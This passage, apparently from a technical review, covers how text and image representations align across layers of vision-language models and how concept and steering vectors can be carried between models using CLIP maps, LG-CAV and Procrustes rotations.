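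The researchers tested just over 100 concepts at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of 34. They collected ten answers from GPT-5 for each image and question, and a smaller model judged whether each answer named the concept. Only one of the two versions of the question gave the category, as in "What animal is in the image?"

When given the category, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and about 70 per cent of the seasons at layer 1. In the early layers, it recognised between 30 and 60 per cent of the emotions and about 25 per cent of the cities, objects, sports and school subjects. It recognised almost none of the famous people, nationalities or tasks such as "translating" at any layer.

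Without the category, only animals were reliably recognisable, at about 45 per cent in layers 1 and 5. Activities fell to 15 per cent at layer 1 but reached 30 per cent at layer 10. Objects reached 25 per cent in the first two layers tested and 40 per cent at layer 10.

The animals are the strongest evidence, since a lucky guess among all possible animals is unlikely. The result for seasons is weaker because there are only four, and random guessing would get at least three right about 5 per cent of the time. The samples are also small, with ten animals and ten activities. In the late layers, GPT-5 even recognised more animals without the category (35 to 40 per cent) than with it (about 15 to 25 per cent), which suggests that differences of this size may not be meaningful.

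Even at layer 1, some of the images contained writing that described the concept instead of a picture of it. Many of the successes with cities and objects came from such images. These successes show that the model connects a written word in an image with the same word in its text input, but they don't show that the word's vector matches photographs of the thing. The researchers did not count how many images contained writing.

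In a separate test with real photographs, the researchers compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with the average image token from 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. From layer 1 to about layer 15, and again from about layer 22, each word's vector was closer to the average for its own fruit than to the average for the other. The cosines fluctuated widely and were sometimes negative, so only comparisons within a layer were informative. The test covered only two words, but it shows that early alignment isn't limited to synthetic images.

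### The collapse in the middle layers

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell to almost zero for nearly every category. It recovered only partly in later layers, mainly for animals, celebrations and cities. In about the same middle layers, the vectors for both fruits were closer to white noise than to any photographs.

A recognisable image shows that the search found a match, but the search can also fail at a layer where text and images are aligned. It may get stuck, the restrictions on the image may exclude the right solution, or averaging over image tokens may hide a match that exists at individual tokens.

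There is evidence for the last explanation. When the researchers compared each word with the most similar single token instead of the average, the right fruit scored higher at every layer, although the difference was smaller in the middle layers. Replacing the weighted average with a plain average in the image search did not prevent the collapse, but this should not help if averaging itself is the problem.

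The search settings also differed between layers. Each token's weight depends on its distance from the centre and on its cosine with the word's vector, divided by a temperature τ. At layers 1, 5 and 30, τ was 0.005, so a cosine higher by 0.05 multiplied a token's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At layers 10 to 25, τ was 0.5, and the same difference multiplied the weight by only 1.1, so the search averaged over tokens much more evenly. The settings can't fully explain the differences in results, because layer 10 also had the higher temperature and still gave good results. Repeating the search at layers 15 and 20 with a low temperature would help show how much the setting matters.

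The collapse may also be specific to Gemma. In InternVL 3 8B, where the researchers tested only animals, recognition remained high in the middle layers, and the fruit test worked at every layer.

### Why the measurements disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from comparing image tokens with different things:

| Study | What it compares image tokens with | Where they match |
|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Output vectors of words | Layers 25 to 26 on average |
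| Venhoff and colleagues | Features of text at the same layer | Later layers |
| *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* | Input embeddings of words | Partly, before the first layer |
| *LatentLens* | Words in context, from various layers | Every layer |
| *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* | A word's vector at the same layer | Layers 1 to 10, and more weakly from layer 25 |

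*LatentLens* helps connect the early and late results. It reports that image tokens entering the language model already resemble text representations from around layers 8 to 16, rather than the input embeddings of single words. This may be because the vision encoder has already processed the whole image, while a word entering the first layer has no context yet. Comparing image and text tokens at the same layer can therefore understate their similarity.

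The findings are compatible if early image tokens contain some of the same concept directions as text and a large component that text lacks. The shared directions would be enough to rank apples above oranges or to guide an image search, but the other component would keep a text autoencoder from rebuilding the tokens. Later layers could then make the tokens as a whole more like text. This account is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from different models.

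Concepts also appear at different layers. In examples from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), the logit lens gave "hat" and "bowl" for image tokens in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" later. For a plate, it gave uninformative tokens until the middle layers, where "plate", "white" and "round" appeared. An average layer such as 25.7 can therefore be far from the layer where a particular concept appears.

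Some concepts may not align at all, even when most others do. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B whose vision encoder had been trained without text. They left out all training pairs for a few concepts that the encoder and the language model each already represented. The model detected these concepts in 21.5 per cent of test images, compared with 87.3 per cent when trained on the full dataset. Gemma's encoder, by contrast, was trained with captions, which may help explain its early alignment.

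### Choosing a layer

The best layer for reading a concept is the one where its direction ranks labelled images most accurately. *LatentLens* suggests that a word's vector may best match image tokens from a different layer, so a user can compare word vectors from several layers with image tokens from several layers. For a concept that covers a small part of the image, the highest token score is worth trying alongside the average, particularly in the middle layers of Gemma 3.

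Picking the best of many layers makes its result look better than it is. With 30 images that show the concept and 30 that don't, useless directions have an average AUROC of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. If 34 layers gave independent results, the best would reach about 0.66 by chance. Results from real layers are correlated, so the inflation is smaller, but the user should still choose the layer on one set of images and measure accuracy on another.

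Steering requires more than a good match, because later layers must still use the changed tokens. Rajaram and colleagues found that steering image tokens in LLaVA-NeXT worked best in the early layers. Setting all image tokens to zero after layer 12 hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions. A coherent description can be wrong, so this result alone doesn't prove that later layers make little use of the image tokens, but the weaker steering in those layers also suggests it. The layers where image tokens most resemble text may therefore be too late for steering to change the answer.

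A sensible starting point is a few layers between the first and the middle of the language model, including the middle layers, where text vectors steered image generation best in the unified models. The user can then test the same strength, relative to the average activation length, at each layer. If neighbouring layers give opposite effects, the user can look for the cause by carrying the earlier vector forward, which means averaging f(h + v₁) − f(h). If the carried vector has the same effect as the original but the vector computed at the later layer does not, the two methods give different directions, and the user can test on labelled images which one better represents the concept.

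## Carrying a direction from one model to another

A user who has found a direction for "striped" in one model must either find it again in the second or fit a map between the two latent spaces, using inputs that both models can process. Within one model, a user can carry a vector forward by adding it at one layer and averaging the resulting change at a later one. This doesn't work between two models because neither computes its activations from the other's.

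### Why raw vectors cannot be compared

The earlier example of doubling one coordinate and halving the weights that read it is a special case. We can multiply every activation h at one layer by any invertible matrix M, and have the next layer begin by multiplying by M⁻¹. The outputs stay the same, but a steering vector u becomes Mu and a reading vector v becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀv. Only their product is unchanged:

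(M⁻¹)ᵀv · Mu = v · u

For example, suppose M rotates a two-dimensional latent space by 90 degrees, moving the direction for "striped" from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0, even though the two versions of the model behave identically. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to end up with the same coordinates, so a cosine near zero between their vectors is not evidence that they represent the concept differently.

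Murphy and Brostow show that normalisation limits this freedom. Many models scale each activation to a fixed length before a layer uses it. Suppose M doubles the first coordinate. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same normalised form with or without M, so any linear correction in the next layer must leave both unchanged, and therefore every other vector too. But (1, 1) normalises to (0.71, 0.71) without M and to (0.89, 0.45) with it, so the correction fails. The next layer can only undo rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

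These changes preserve angles, so the angles between a model's own concept vectors are not arbitrary. If "striped" is closer to "spotted" than to "angry" in two models, the models have a real similarity, even if the cosine between their vectors for "striped" is zero. But the fact that these changes preserve angles within one model doesn't imply that two independently trained models have the same angles.

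### Mapping a model's features into CLIP

CLIP has a text encoder, so a map from another model's features to CLIP's image embeddings makes those features comparable with any phrase. Moayeri and colleagues call this text-to-concept. They ran the ImageNet training images through both models and fitted an affine map, which is a matrix W and a constant vector b, by minimising the average of

‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

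Here f(x) is the model's feature vector for image x, and g(x) is CLIP's embedding of the same image. The fit needs no labels, and the same map works for every phrase. Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because a more flexible one could change the meaning of the features.

The mapped features can also be read in the model's own space. If t is the text embedding of "striped" and z is a feature vector, then

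t · (Wᵀz + b) = (Wt) · z + t · b

so Wt is a reading vector for "striped" in the original model. Using cosines instead of dot products also divides by the length of the mapped vector, which can change the ranking of images.

The earlier AUROC of 0.8 comes from RIVAL10, a dataset with attribute labels that Moayeri and colleagues used only for checking. A linear classifier given only the concept scores identified the class of 93.8 per cent of the images. As with the "wings" scores, an attribute's association with a class can raise both figures.

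The models had about 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million in the CLIP image encoder, and were trained only on ImageNet images. Some of them still classified images by phrase more accurately than CLIP did, particularly by colour.

Moayeri and colleagues also tried the opposite direction, fitting a map from CLIP to the other model and applying it to the text embedding. This worked less well, possibly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than most of the other models' features. A linear map from 512 dimensions can't reproduce variation in more than 512 of the 2,048 dimensions in a typical image network. The modality gap may also contribute, since the map is fitted only on image embeddings and text embeddings lie in a different region.

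Researchers can also use a map into CLIP's space to describe an unlabelled vector in words. Moayeri and colleagues took the class vectors from the final layers of three ImageNet classifiers, mapped them into CLIP's space and gave them to an existing system that generates text from CLIP embeddings. In a study with human judges, the text described the right class in over 92 per cent of cases.

### Testing whether a classifier needs the concept

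Ranking images by a mapped score doesn't show whether the original model uses the concept. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test this by erasing concepts. They fit one map from a classifier's features to CLIP and another map back, and centre the image and text embeddings to reduce the effect of the modality gap. They then remove concepts from an image's representation and run the classifier's final part on what is left. The method looks for two kinds of explanation:

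- An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that is enough for the prediction. The classifier gives the same answer when all the other listed concepts are gone, and no concept in the set is superfluous.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose removal changes the prediction while all the others stay. Again, no concept in the set is superfluous.

For some correctly classified images of ships, removing the score for "harbour" alone was enough to change the answer. For others, changing it required removing both a positive score for "bay" and a negative score for "countryside". TCAV would miss such a combination because it tests one concept at a time.

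Erasing one concept can affect others. Canizales and colleagues tested three erasure methods, including a new one that looks for the vector closest in similarity to the original that is at right angles to every erased concept. Suppose "harbour" and "bay" are vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, and an image has a dot product of 0.3 with each. Projecting out "harbour" lowers the image's dot product with "bay" to 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.12. The prediction may then change because of the lower value for "bay", even though only "harbour" appears in the explanation.

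Proving that a set of concepts is enough to preserve the prediction would require testing every combination of the remaining concepts, which takes over a million runs when 20 remain. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. They then need only one run, with all the remaining concepts erased. They report evidence for this assumption, but it could fail for a concept that counts against the predicted class.

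The method was applied to CLIP itself and to two image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, using RIVAL10 and satellite images. A few short explanations covered a large majority of the images in each set. For the two classifiers, the results also depend on the maps between their features and CLIP's. If mapping an image's features to CLIP and back already changes the prediction, a change after a concept is erased is weak evidence that the prediction depended on that concept.

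### Training a direction to match CLIP's scores

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, skip the map between spaces and train one vector at a time. CLIP scores a pool of images, called probe images, for the phrase. Gradient descent then adjusts a vector v in the target model to minimise the average of

(cos(v, f(x)) − s(x))²

where s(x) is CLIP's score for probe image x. Both models stay fixed, and only v changes.

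Cosines in the two models can have very different ranges, so matching the raw scores didn't reliably improve the vectors. Huang and colleagues therefore rescale CLIP's scores to the mean and standard deviation of cosines between pairs of images in the target model:

s′ = σ_target (s − μ_CLIP) / σ_CLIP + μ_target

If CLIP's scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the target's cosines average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, a CLIP score of 0.24 becomes 0.70, because both are two standard deviations above their means. This rescaling keeps the images in the same order. Without it, v would have to point away from the component that all the target's activations share to bring its cosines down to CLIP's range.

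The method also averages over several templates and gives more weight to probe images that are about equally similar to all the labelled examples of the concept. This weighting needs labelled images, so the full method is not label-free. Huang and colleagues report better results than earlier CAV methods on nine image networks, measured by the vector's accuracy as a classifier and its average cosine with the gradient of a related class score. A vector for "wings" that only detected birds could do well on the cosine measure.

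LG-CAV and text-to-concept would find the same vector, Wt, if both used the same images and LG-CAV fitted plain dot products with a constant term instead of cosines. This is because the least-squares solution for a weighted sum of CLIP's coordinates is the same weighted sum of the solutions for each coordinate. The methods therefore differ in the cosines, the weighting and the choice of images. Text-to-concept is more practical for many phrases because it fits W once for all of them.

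### Which of CLIP's errors carry over

Both methods learn from CLIP, so they copy any error that the target model's features can predict. If CLIP's score for "wings" is high for every bird, the vector that best reproduces that score detects birds. The text encoder's mistakes, such as its poor handling of "not", carry over too. More probe images won't fix these errors, because CLIP scores them the same way.

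Errors that the target model's features can't predict tend to average out. If CLIP scores a few striped shirts too low for reasons unrelated to those features, the errors have little effect on a fit over thousands of images. This may help explain how mapped models could recognise colours better than CLIP.

Neither method can find a concept that CLIP fails to score. Because CLIP is weak at detecting tumours, for example, a vector trained on its scores would probably be poor even in a medical model that recognises them well. The fit also returns a vector even if the target model doesn't represent the concept. A low correlation between the new scores and CLIP's on held-out images suggests this problem, but a high correlation only means that the two models agree.

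### Fitting a rotation between two models

An affine map can stretch some directions and shrink others. A Procrustes map can only rotate or reflect, so it preserves every length and angle if the two models have the same width. Let x₁ to x_n be centred vectors from the first model and y₁ to y_n their counterparts in the second. The map R minimises

‖Rx₁ − y₁‖² + … + ‖Rx_n − y_n‖²

Since R doesn't change the length of any x, this is the same as maximising the sum of the dot products y_i · Rx_i. With the x's as the rows of a matrix X and the y's as the rows of Y, the solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

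YᵀX = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The columns of V and U are paired directions, one in each model, along which the matched vectors vary together. The diagonal matrix Σ contains the strength of each pairing. R maps each direction to its partner regardless of that strength.

As an example without centring, suppose "red" is (1, 0) in the first model and (0, 1) in the second, while "blue" is (0, 1) in the first and (−1, 0) in the second. Then R is a 90-degree rotation. It sends the first model's vector for "striped", (0.6, 0.8), to (−0.8, 0.6), even though "striped" was not used in the fit. Reading and steering vectors use the same R because (R⁻¹)ᵀ = R for a rotation, but an affine map would have to treat them differently.

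If the models have different widths, R keeps only the directions that can be matched, so a mapped vector may need rescaling. The number of pairs also limits R, since n centred vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions.

A good fit on the pairs used to compute R proves very little. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation between the six emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and those of Qwen3-VL, which gave matched vectors cosines of 0.98 to 1.00. But replacing one model's vectors with random directions still gave 0.87. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a rotation can line them up fairly well with almost any small set of vectors. When they fitted R on five emotions and tested it on the sixth, the average cosine was 0.31 for the real vectors and near zero for random ones.

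### Emotion vectors in different models

Before any mapping, the cosines between the emotion vectors of Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL were near zero for all seven sources of examples. Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation without emotional examples. They ran 3,000 images through both models, centred the two sets of activations and computed the Procrustes map between them. The table shows the results for vectors from AffectNet's faces. The last column gives the rise in the log-probability of the matching emotion when the researchers added Ministral-3's vectors to Qwen3-VL's image tokens.

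| Images used to fit the map | Mean cosine | Range | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 0 | – | almost none |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.47 | 0.40–0.55 | 3.33 |
| Neutral faces | 0.70 | 0.66–0.76 | 4.11 |

The mapped vectors had 67 per cent of the effect of Qwen3-VL's own vectors (4.96) with ImageNet photographs and 83 per cent with neutral faces. Neutral faces probably work better because they vary in the facial features that also express emotion, such as the shape of the mouth. ImageNet photographs vary in many other ways, and 3,000 of them determine at most 2,999 of the 4,096 dimensions.

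The same maps also transferred vectors derived from text. After mapping, the vectors derived from stories in Ministral-3 steered Qwen3-VL's interpretation of faces towards the intended emotion, despite cosines of only 0.18 to 0.29.

To find out which part of the vectors produces the steering effect, Xing and colleagues aligned their three models in a common space and averaged each emotion's vectors over models and sources. The differences between the six averages span a subspace of at most five dimensions. The original vectors had an average cosine of about 0.6 with their projections into this subspace, so roughly 36 per cent of their squared length lies in it. In Qwen3-VL, the projections steered slightly better than the original vectors, and the parts outside the subspace had very little effect.

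The averages also steered the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, which had contributed no emotion vectors. Fitting a map to Gemma's coordinates still required running the same images through Gemma.

### The examples matter more than the model

Xing and colleagues also compared the relations among the six emotions without fitting a map. For each set of vectors, they used two measures:

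- Linear CKA starts from the table of dot products between the centred vectors. It is the cosine between two such tables, each read as one long list.
- RSA ranks the 15 distances between pairs of emotions and computes the rank correlation between two such rankings.

Rotating one model's vectors changes neither measure. The table separates comparisons that change only the model from those that change only the source of the examples.

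| What differs | Comparisons | CKA, range | CKA, median | RSA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 21 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The source of examples | 63 | 0.69–0.98 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The RSA values are more informative than the CKA values. Two sets of six random directions would also have a CKA close to 1, because nearly all the angles between directions within each set would be close to 90 degrees, but their average RSA would be zero.

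Changing the source therefore altered the relations between emotions more than changing the model did. Much of the difference came from RAF-DB, the collection of real faces in which disgust is closer to happiness than to anger. Within a model, RAF-DB's median RSA with the other sources was 0.04, while the median among those other sources was 0.75. But RAF-DB vectors from different models agreed, with RSA values of 0.87 to 0.93.

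These results cover six concepts in three models of similar size, all given the same examples. Quirks of the photographs could therefore make the models look more alike than they are. But a user who fits "angry" on different sets of faces in two models may mistake a difference between the photographs for a difference between the models.

### Models with a common origin

Some pairs of models have related coordinates. Without any mapping, the emotion vectors of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 had cosines of 0.93 to 0.94 when derived from text and 0.66 to 0.72 when derived from images. Xing and colleagues suggest that this may be because InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3. A model trained from existing weights starts with their coordinates, and nothing in the training favors rotating them.

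Directions are most commonly carried from a model to its fine-tuned version. Khayatan and colleagues (2025) compared concept vectors in a multimodal language model before and after fine-tuning. For each concept, they computed a shift vector, the average change in the activations of examples that show the concept. They found that adding this shift vector to the original concept vector recovers much of the fine-tuned one.

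For a difference of means, an exact version of this follows from arithmetic. If m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations with and without the concept, and a prime marks the fine-tuned model, then

m₁′ − m₀′ = (m₁ − m₀) + [(m₁′ − m₁) − (m₀′ − m₀)]

The recovery is therefore partly guaranteed by construction, and the size of the term in square brackets matters more. If the term is small compared with the original vector, the user can keep that vector. Otherwise, there is little reason to correct the old vector, because computing the term takes the same examples as fitting a new one.

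### Rotating the vectors that raise a word's score

Emotion vectors describe how activations differ between examples. Murphy and Brostow test whether a rotation can also map one model's Jacobian vectors to another's. A word's Jacobian vector, v_t = Jᵀw_t, points in the direction that most raises that word's score. Any model that produces words has such a vector for every word in its vocabulary, so vectors from two models can be paired by word, without example images.

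They first tested 56 transfers between language models from different families. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. In the middle layers, adding the rotated vector made the intended word the most likely prediction in 95.5 per cent of cases. The figure was 91.7 per cent with an unconstrained linear map and 98.2 per cent with the receiving model's own vector.

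A stricter test is to compare side effects, meaning how steering towards one word affects others. Steering towards "dog", for example, should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow computed the rank correlation between the side effects of the mapped vector and those of the receiving model's own vector, over about 2,500 other words. The correlation was 0.72 for rotations and 0.78 for unconstrained maps in late layers, and 0.78 and 0.85 in the middle layers. Rotations thus keep 92 per cent of the correlation that unconstrained maps achieve, though this doesn't measure the share of edits that succeed. Correcting for how strongly each model's vectors vary along each axis closed most of the gap between the two kinds of map.

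The vectors also carry over to models that handle images. The table compares a rotation with an unconstrained linear map and the receiving model's own vector.

| Receiving model | Measure | Rotation | Linear map | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL, an image generator | Draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| ImageNet classifiers | Relative rise in the class score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |

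### Turning a dog into an elephant

Murphy and Brostow subtracted one word's vector from another's in a language model, such as "dog" from "elephant". They rotated the difference into the space of Qwen3-VL-2B's vision encoder and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph. When the vector came from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, Qwen3-VL reported an elephant.

The 87 per cent is an average over four source models. Three are text-only and averaged 91 per cent; the fourth, Gemma 3, also processes images. The comparison in the table depends on the strength of steering, because each map was tested at the strength that worked best for it on other objects. With both at the strength chosen for the linear map, the linear map succeeded in 85 per cent of cases and the rotation in 72 per cent.

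Several controls help rule out simpler explanations:

- Fitting the rotation on wrongly matched words reduced the success rate to zero in a test with two dogs side by side. In the same test, adding the correctly rotated vector to one half of the picture changed the answer for that half alone in 92 per cent of cases.
- Rotating ordinary word embeddings (GloVe) instead of Jacobian vectors gave 51 per cent. General similarity between words therefore explains part of the transfer.
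- On ten questions about attributes that didn't name the object, the answers matched the new object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent without steering.
- The difference vector made the model name the new object in 38 per cent of unrelated photographs and 26 per cent of plain grey images.

The last result is a reason for caution. If the vector only altered the dog already in the picture, it should do nothing to a grey image. Some of its effect must therefore come from inserting the new object regardless of what the picture shows.

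The test covered only 12 classes of everyday object, combined into 24 pairs, so a few easy or difficult classes could shift the average considerably. In a related test with the same classes and a rotation fitted on 512 words, the success rate was 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 66 to 93. None of the 12 classes was an attribute or an emotion, so the result may not hold for "striped" or "angry". The method also requires a single-token word.

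In that related test, Jacobian vectors did about twice as well as activations, which had a success rate of 41 per cent. Most of this advantage came from clutter in the images used to compute the activations. With clean photographs of single objects and a new set of words for fitting, the rates were 58 per cent for Jacobian vectors and 47 per cent for activations.

Qwen3-VL learned from paired images and text, which might explain why vectors from language models work in it. The ImageNet classifiers in the table learned only to assign each picture one of 1,000 class numbers. Transfer was still positive for all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, but its effect was only 23 per cent of that of the classifier's own vector. About two thirds of this effect also applied to closely related classes, so the rotated vector mostly identifies the general category and only partly the specific class.

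Transfer of Jacobian vectors is also limited for dual-encoder models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. When Murphy and Brostow removed what the models' text encoders could explain, the vision encoders' Jacobian vectors no longer matched those of language models. They conclude that a model's Jacobian vectors seem to match those of other models only if it is trained all the way to a meaningful output, such as words or classes.

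### Relations transfer, coordinates do not

A rotation with uniform scaling can map one set of centred vectors exactly onto another if and only if all the dot products within the two sets are equal up to a constant factor. How well a rotation fits therefore measures how similar the relations between concepts are in the two models. The coordinates themselves don't transfer, except between models trained from a common starting point.

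Before fitting a map, a user can check these relations for a concept such as "striped" by computing its cosine with the vectors for a few hundred other words in each model and correlating the two lists. If the correlation is low, the models place "striped" differently among the other concepts, and a rotation fitted on those words is unlikely to carry it well. If it is high, the user can fit a rotation without "striped", "stripes" and similar words, then test whether it carries "striped" better than a rotation fitted on mismatched pairs.

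The receiving model's own vectors did better than mapped ones in all three rows of the table. If the receiving model can process the phrase itself, it is usually better to find the direction in that model. A map is most useful for models without text input, such as an image classifier, because the alternative is to collect example images for every concept.
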